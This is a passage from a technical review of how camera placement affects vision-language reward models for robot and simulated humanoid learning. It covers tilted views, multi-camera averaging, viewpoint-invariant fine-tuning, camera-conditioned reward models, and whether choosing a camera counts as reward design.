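- **In front of and behind:** a camera on the left, because the front camera can't properly show which object is nearer.
- **Close to and inside:** a front camera tilted 45 degrees downwards. It shows distance in both horizontal directions at once and can see into a container.

Tilting a camera downwards makes a block's movement away from it appear as an upward shift in the picture. Ignoring perspective, if the camera points downwards at an angle $\theta$, moving the block a distance $d$ away shifts it up the picture by $d\sin\theta$, and lifting it by $h$ shifts it up by $h\cos\theta$. For a level camera, $\theta$ is 0, so moving the block away produces no shift. At 45 degrees, moving it 10 centimetres away and lifting it 10 centimetres each shift it up by about 7.1 centimetres.

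From a tilted camera, a block behind another can look like a block on top of it. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give this example in *AnyviewMeter* to explain why a reward model should take the camera's position into account. The ambiguity probably mattered less for Mahmoudieh and colleagues, who used a planar setup for their manipulation tasks.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues explain their choice of cameras but didn't train agents with an unsuitable camera for comparison. The geometry still applies to the plain CLIP reward. An image from a level front camera would give even a perfect encoder little information about whether one puck had been pushed behind another.

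### Changing only the camera

In the standard humanoid simulation, the camera moves with the agent. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced it with a fixed camera angled slightly downwards, because the original view made some tasks impossible to judge. When the colours had already been made more realistic, this change raised the success rate for kneeling from 91 to 100 percent. They consider the camera less important than the colours for this task.

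The comparison is controlled but small. In the main results, each success rate comes from 100 attempts by the best of a few trained agents. If the same is true here, another training run with the original camera might have closed the gap. The researchers also didn't test the new camera with the original colours, so its effect there is unknown.

Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, tested the camera on a much larger scale. They used a simulated humanoid with a cube beside it and 256 descriptions, such as "standing up" and "sitting on top of a box". Instead of training an agent on the score, they first searched 2.5 million stored poses for the one that best matched each description. One search used only a front camera. The other used the average score from three cameras, one at the front and one 45 degrees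 to each side. They then scored the chosen poses from several directions:

| Cameras used in the search | Front | 22.5° left | 45° left | 45° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front only | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
| All three | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.612 |

These scores are higher than the usual 0.2 to 0.3 because each CLIP-type model has its own scale, and the main model here was EVA02-E-14+. The poses from the front-only search lose between 0.04 and 0.05 when the camera moves 45 degrees, which is a large drop on this scale. By comparison, searching a collection of poses from random movement instead of a collection designed for variety lowered the average front score by only 0.013. The poses from the three-camera search score almost the same from every direction, including 22.5 degrees left, where the search had no camera.

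Part of the drop comes from the search itself. Choosing the highest front score out of millions favours poses that the model happens to overrate from the front. An agent in training searches in a similar way, so the problem is relevant to rewards. But it could have been specific to one model, so Cachet and colleagues scored the same poses with four others. With one of these, a ViT-H-14 trained on MetaCLIP, the two sets scored about the same from the front (0.420 and 0.419). From the left, the front-only poses scored 0.402 and the three-camera poses 0.417. So the front-only poses did match their descriptions less well from the side, at least by other models' scores.

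The researchers illustrate six of these failures. In a "downward-facing dog" yoga pose, the body hides a badly placed right leg. For "holding a blue box", the box seems to be next to the humanoid in the front view, but the side views show a wide gap. In a "boxing guard", the humanoid looks fine from the front but is about to fall over. Searching with three cameras produced more stable poses, although the method doesn't explicitly optimize for stability.

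In Roy and colleagues' button-pressing test, the unmodified model's score fell far more consistently from one camera position than from the other two. Choosing the best of the three cameras would have made the reward less misleading, but the reward would still have tended to fall when it should have risen.

### Switching cameras during a task

*MARVL* reports a harsher test, in which the researchers replayed successful attempts and switched the camera at random every five steps. The raw reward fluctuated drastically with each change of view. When they plotted image vectors from five Meta-World tasks filmed by three cameras, the vectors clustered by camera instead of by task.

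A fixed camera could still give a useful reward. Suppose one camera's score rises from 0.22 to 0.27 during a task, and another's rises from 0.26 to 0.31. The constant difference of 0.04 does no harm, but switching between the cameras changes the score by nearly as much as the entire rise of 0.05. The switching test shows why the camera shouldn't move during training, but not whether the score rises correctly from any one position. The earlier plots of successful attempts, which are discouraging, are better evidence on that question.

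Wrist-mounted cameras are a special case because the agent controls the view. If some angles score higher regardless of the task, the agent can collect reward by moving the camera to those angles.

To make the score less dependent on the camera, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images of simulated scenes from different angles. They trained one encoder to represent the scene and another to represent the viewpoint. A third network then reconstructed an image from the scene vector of one image and the viewpoint vector of another, which only works if the first vector describes the scene and the second describes the viewpoint. The reward model kept only the scene encoder, and its score stayed consistent when the camera switched.

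Agents trained with the complete *MARVL* method learned to press a button and open a drawer from each of three camera positions. The policy read positions directly from the simulator and also received a success signal, so the camera affected only the additional reward, which limits what the result shows about robustness to camera placement. *MARVL* didn't repeat the test with unmodified CLIP, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed.

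### Averaging over several cameras

Cui and colleagues noticed that the same attempts at opening a microwave scored differently from different angles, and they recommend averaging the score over several viewpoints. They used the difference score, which subtracts the first frame. This can remove a constant difference between cameras, but a door swinging towards the camera still looks different from one swinging sideways.

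One research group suggests favouring goal images that resemble the robot's own view when a second camera isn't possible. When the group averages over several goal images, its program first pairs each one with the most similar picture of the unfinished task.

Cachet and colleagues put averaging over cameras into a formula. With $q$ for the pose, $x$ for the sentence, $R_k(q)$ for the picture from camera $k$, and $f$ and $g$ for the image and text encoders, whose vectors have length 1, the score from $m$ cameras is

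$$S(q,x)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(R_k(q)\big)\cdot g(x)=\left(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\big(R_k(q)\big)\right)\cdot g(x)$$

With the second form, a program can average the image vectors once and reuse the result for any sentence. Computing three-camera vectors for 2.5 million poses took about 58 hours, but searching them for a new sentence then took 0.015 seconds. An agent in training keeps producing new poses, so it can't reuse stored vectors, and three cameras require three times as much computation as one. Cachet and colleagues avoided this by training a small network to predict the averaged vector from the positions of the humanoid's joints and the cube. The network was about 40,000 times faster, but it needs exact positions, which are readily available only in a simulator.

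An invented example shows how averaging scores across cameras helps with the box. If the box is far behind the humanoid, the score is 0.27 from the front camera and 0.21 from each of the two side cameras. If the humanoid is holding the box, the scores are 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. The wrong pose scores higher from the front camera alone, but the right pose has the higher average, 0.25 compared with 0.23.

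Cachet and colleagues used three cameras for all the agents they trained on CLIP-type scores, so these runs don't show how much worse one camera would have been. *RMTL* also trains agents on an average score, taken over six cameras. The cameras gave clearly different scores for the same frame, and in two example attempts the average changed more smoothly than any single camera's score. But smoothness is a weak test, because averaging six noisy scores makes them smoother even if all six are misleading.

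Averaging scores across cameras can also make the reward less clear. Suppose only one of three cameras can see a peg going into a hole, and its score rises by 0.03. The average then rises by only 0.01. If the cameras have equal and independent noise, averaging divides the noise by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, but divides the useful rise by 3, so the one camera with a view of the peg would have given a clearer reward on its own.

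Tu and colleagues found that averaging predictions from several cameras can be worse than using the best camera alone. They tested Robometer, a reward model trained to predict a task's progress from robot video, on 30 attempts at picking up a cube. The correlation between its predictions and actual progress was 0.79 for the best camera, 0.43 when they averaged it with the worst camera, and 0.50 when they averaged all five. Although Robometer isn't CLIP, a bad camera would affect an average of CLIP scores in the same way.

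### Telling the model where the camera is

Tu and colleagues instead gave the model information about the cameras. For each patch of the picture, they calculated the line in space along which the camera sees it. With $c$ for the camera's position and $d$ for the line's direction, six numbers describe the line:

$$r=(d,\;c\times d)$$

The cross product $c\times d$ distinguishes parallel lines that start from different places. A small network uses the six numbers to adjust the patch's features, so the model can account for where each patch was seen from.

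Fine-tuning Robometer with this information, rather than without it, reduced its average error from 0.117 to 0.092 on a cube-picking task. The model predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test cameras had a narrower field of view than those used in training.

With two cameras, processing both pictures together helped much more than knowing the camera's position. When the second camera was at a far side angle, averaging separate predictions gave an error of 0.101, processing both pictures together gave 0.037, and adding the camera information reduced that to 0.034. A second camera can show what the arm hides from the first, which information about a camera's position can't do.

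These results don't carry over directly to CLIP rewards. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task, with 420 training attempts per task in simulation, most of them labelled with their true progress. They ran each comparison once, and they haven't yet trained a robot with the resulting rewards.

Reward models trained on robot data can still be affected by camera position. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) tested such models on the same attempts filmed from a second position. The reward changed by 18.5 percent for ReWiND, described earlier, and by 3.2 percent for DiTaR, the paper's own model. These percentages don't measure how much a change in reward would harm learning. In a Meta-World example with a zoomed camera, ReWiND's reward was lower throughout but still rose during the task, so an agent could probably still have learned from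 it.

### Is choosing a camera a form of reward design?

Moving the camera changes the reward for every pose, much as editing a hand-coded rule would. A researcher who trains agents with different camera positions and keeps the most successful position is therefore choosing a reward function by its results. That choice uses the researcher's own knowledge of what success looks like, which the goal sentence was supposed to supply.

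Trying several camera positions and reporting only the best result can make a poor method look good. Suppose a CLIP reward gives each training run only a 10 percent chance of success. With one independent run for each of six cameras, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^6$, or about 47 percent.

Choosing a camera probably takes much less work than writing a reward. A person can look at the picture and check whether the drawer is visible and whether the arm is likely to cover it. Trying several cameras mostly takes computer time. *MARVL* reports about an hour of training per task, so at that rate six cameras would take about six hours.

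This reply is convincing when one camera view works for many goals, but weaker when the view depends on the goal. Mahmoudieh and colleagues needed three views for their nine relations, and somebody had to work out which view suited each relation. That is still far less work than writing a reward for every task, but a user who only types a sentence would not know to choose a view.

Software might eventually choose the camera position. *Viewpoint-Agnostic Manipulation Policies with Strategic Vantage Selection* (2025) describes a method that searches for informative camera positions, and *Viewpoint Matters* (2026) describes one that learns to select views from demonstrations. On some tasks, the second method did better with one camera than systems with several. But both methods select views to help the robot's policy choose actions, and those views may not be good for judging the result.

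A policy that works from camera images is itself sensitive to viewpoint. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 3.1 percent on four real-robot tasks for policies that copied demonstrations from a fixed view, against 68.1 percent for policies also trained to estimate where the objects and gripper were relative to the camera. If the policy and the reward share a camera, a user who moves it to improve the reward may therefore have to retrain the policy. Using separate cameras avoids this, and the robot no longer needs the reward camera after training.

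The strength of a published claim that a reward is zero-shot depends partly on when and why the researchers chose the camera. They can check before training that the object is visible without undermining the claim, but choosing the camera by success rate does undermine it, unless they then test that camera on new tasks. Rocamonde and colleagues say they moved their camera to make the poses possible to judge, and they made the change for the whole humanoid environment. Cachet and colleagues used the same three cameras for all 256 descriptions, so they could not have tailored the view to each one.
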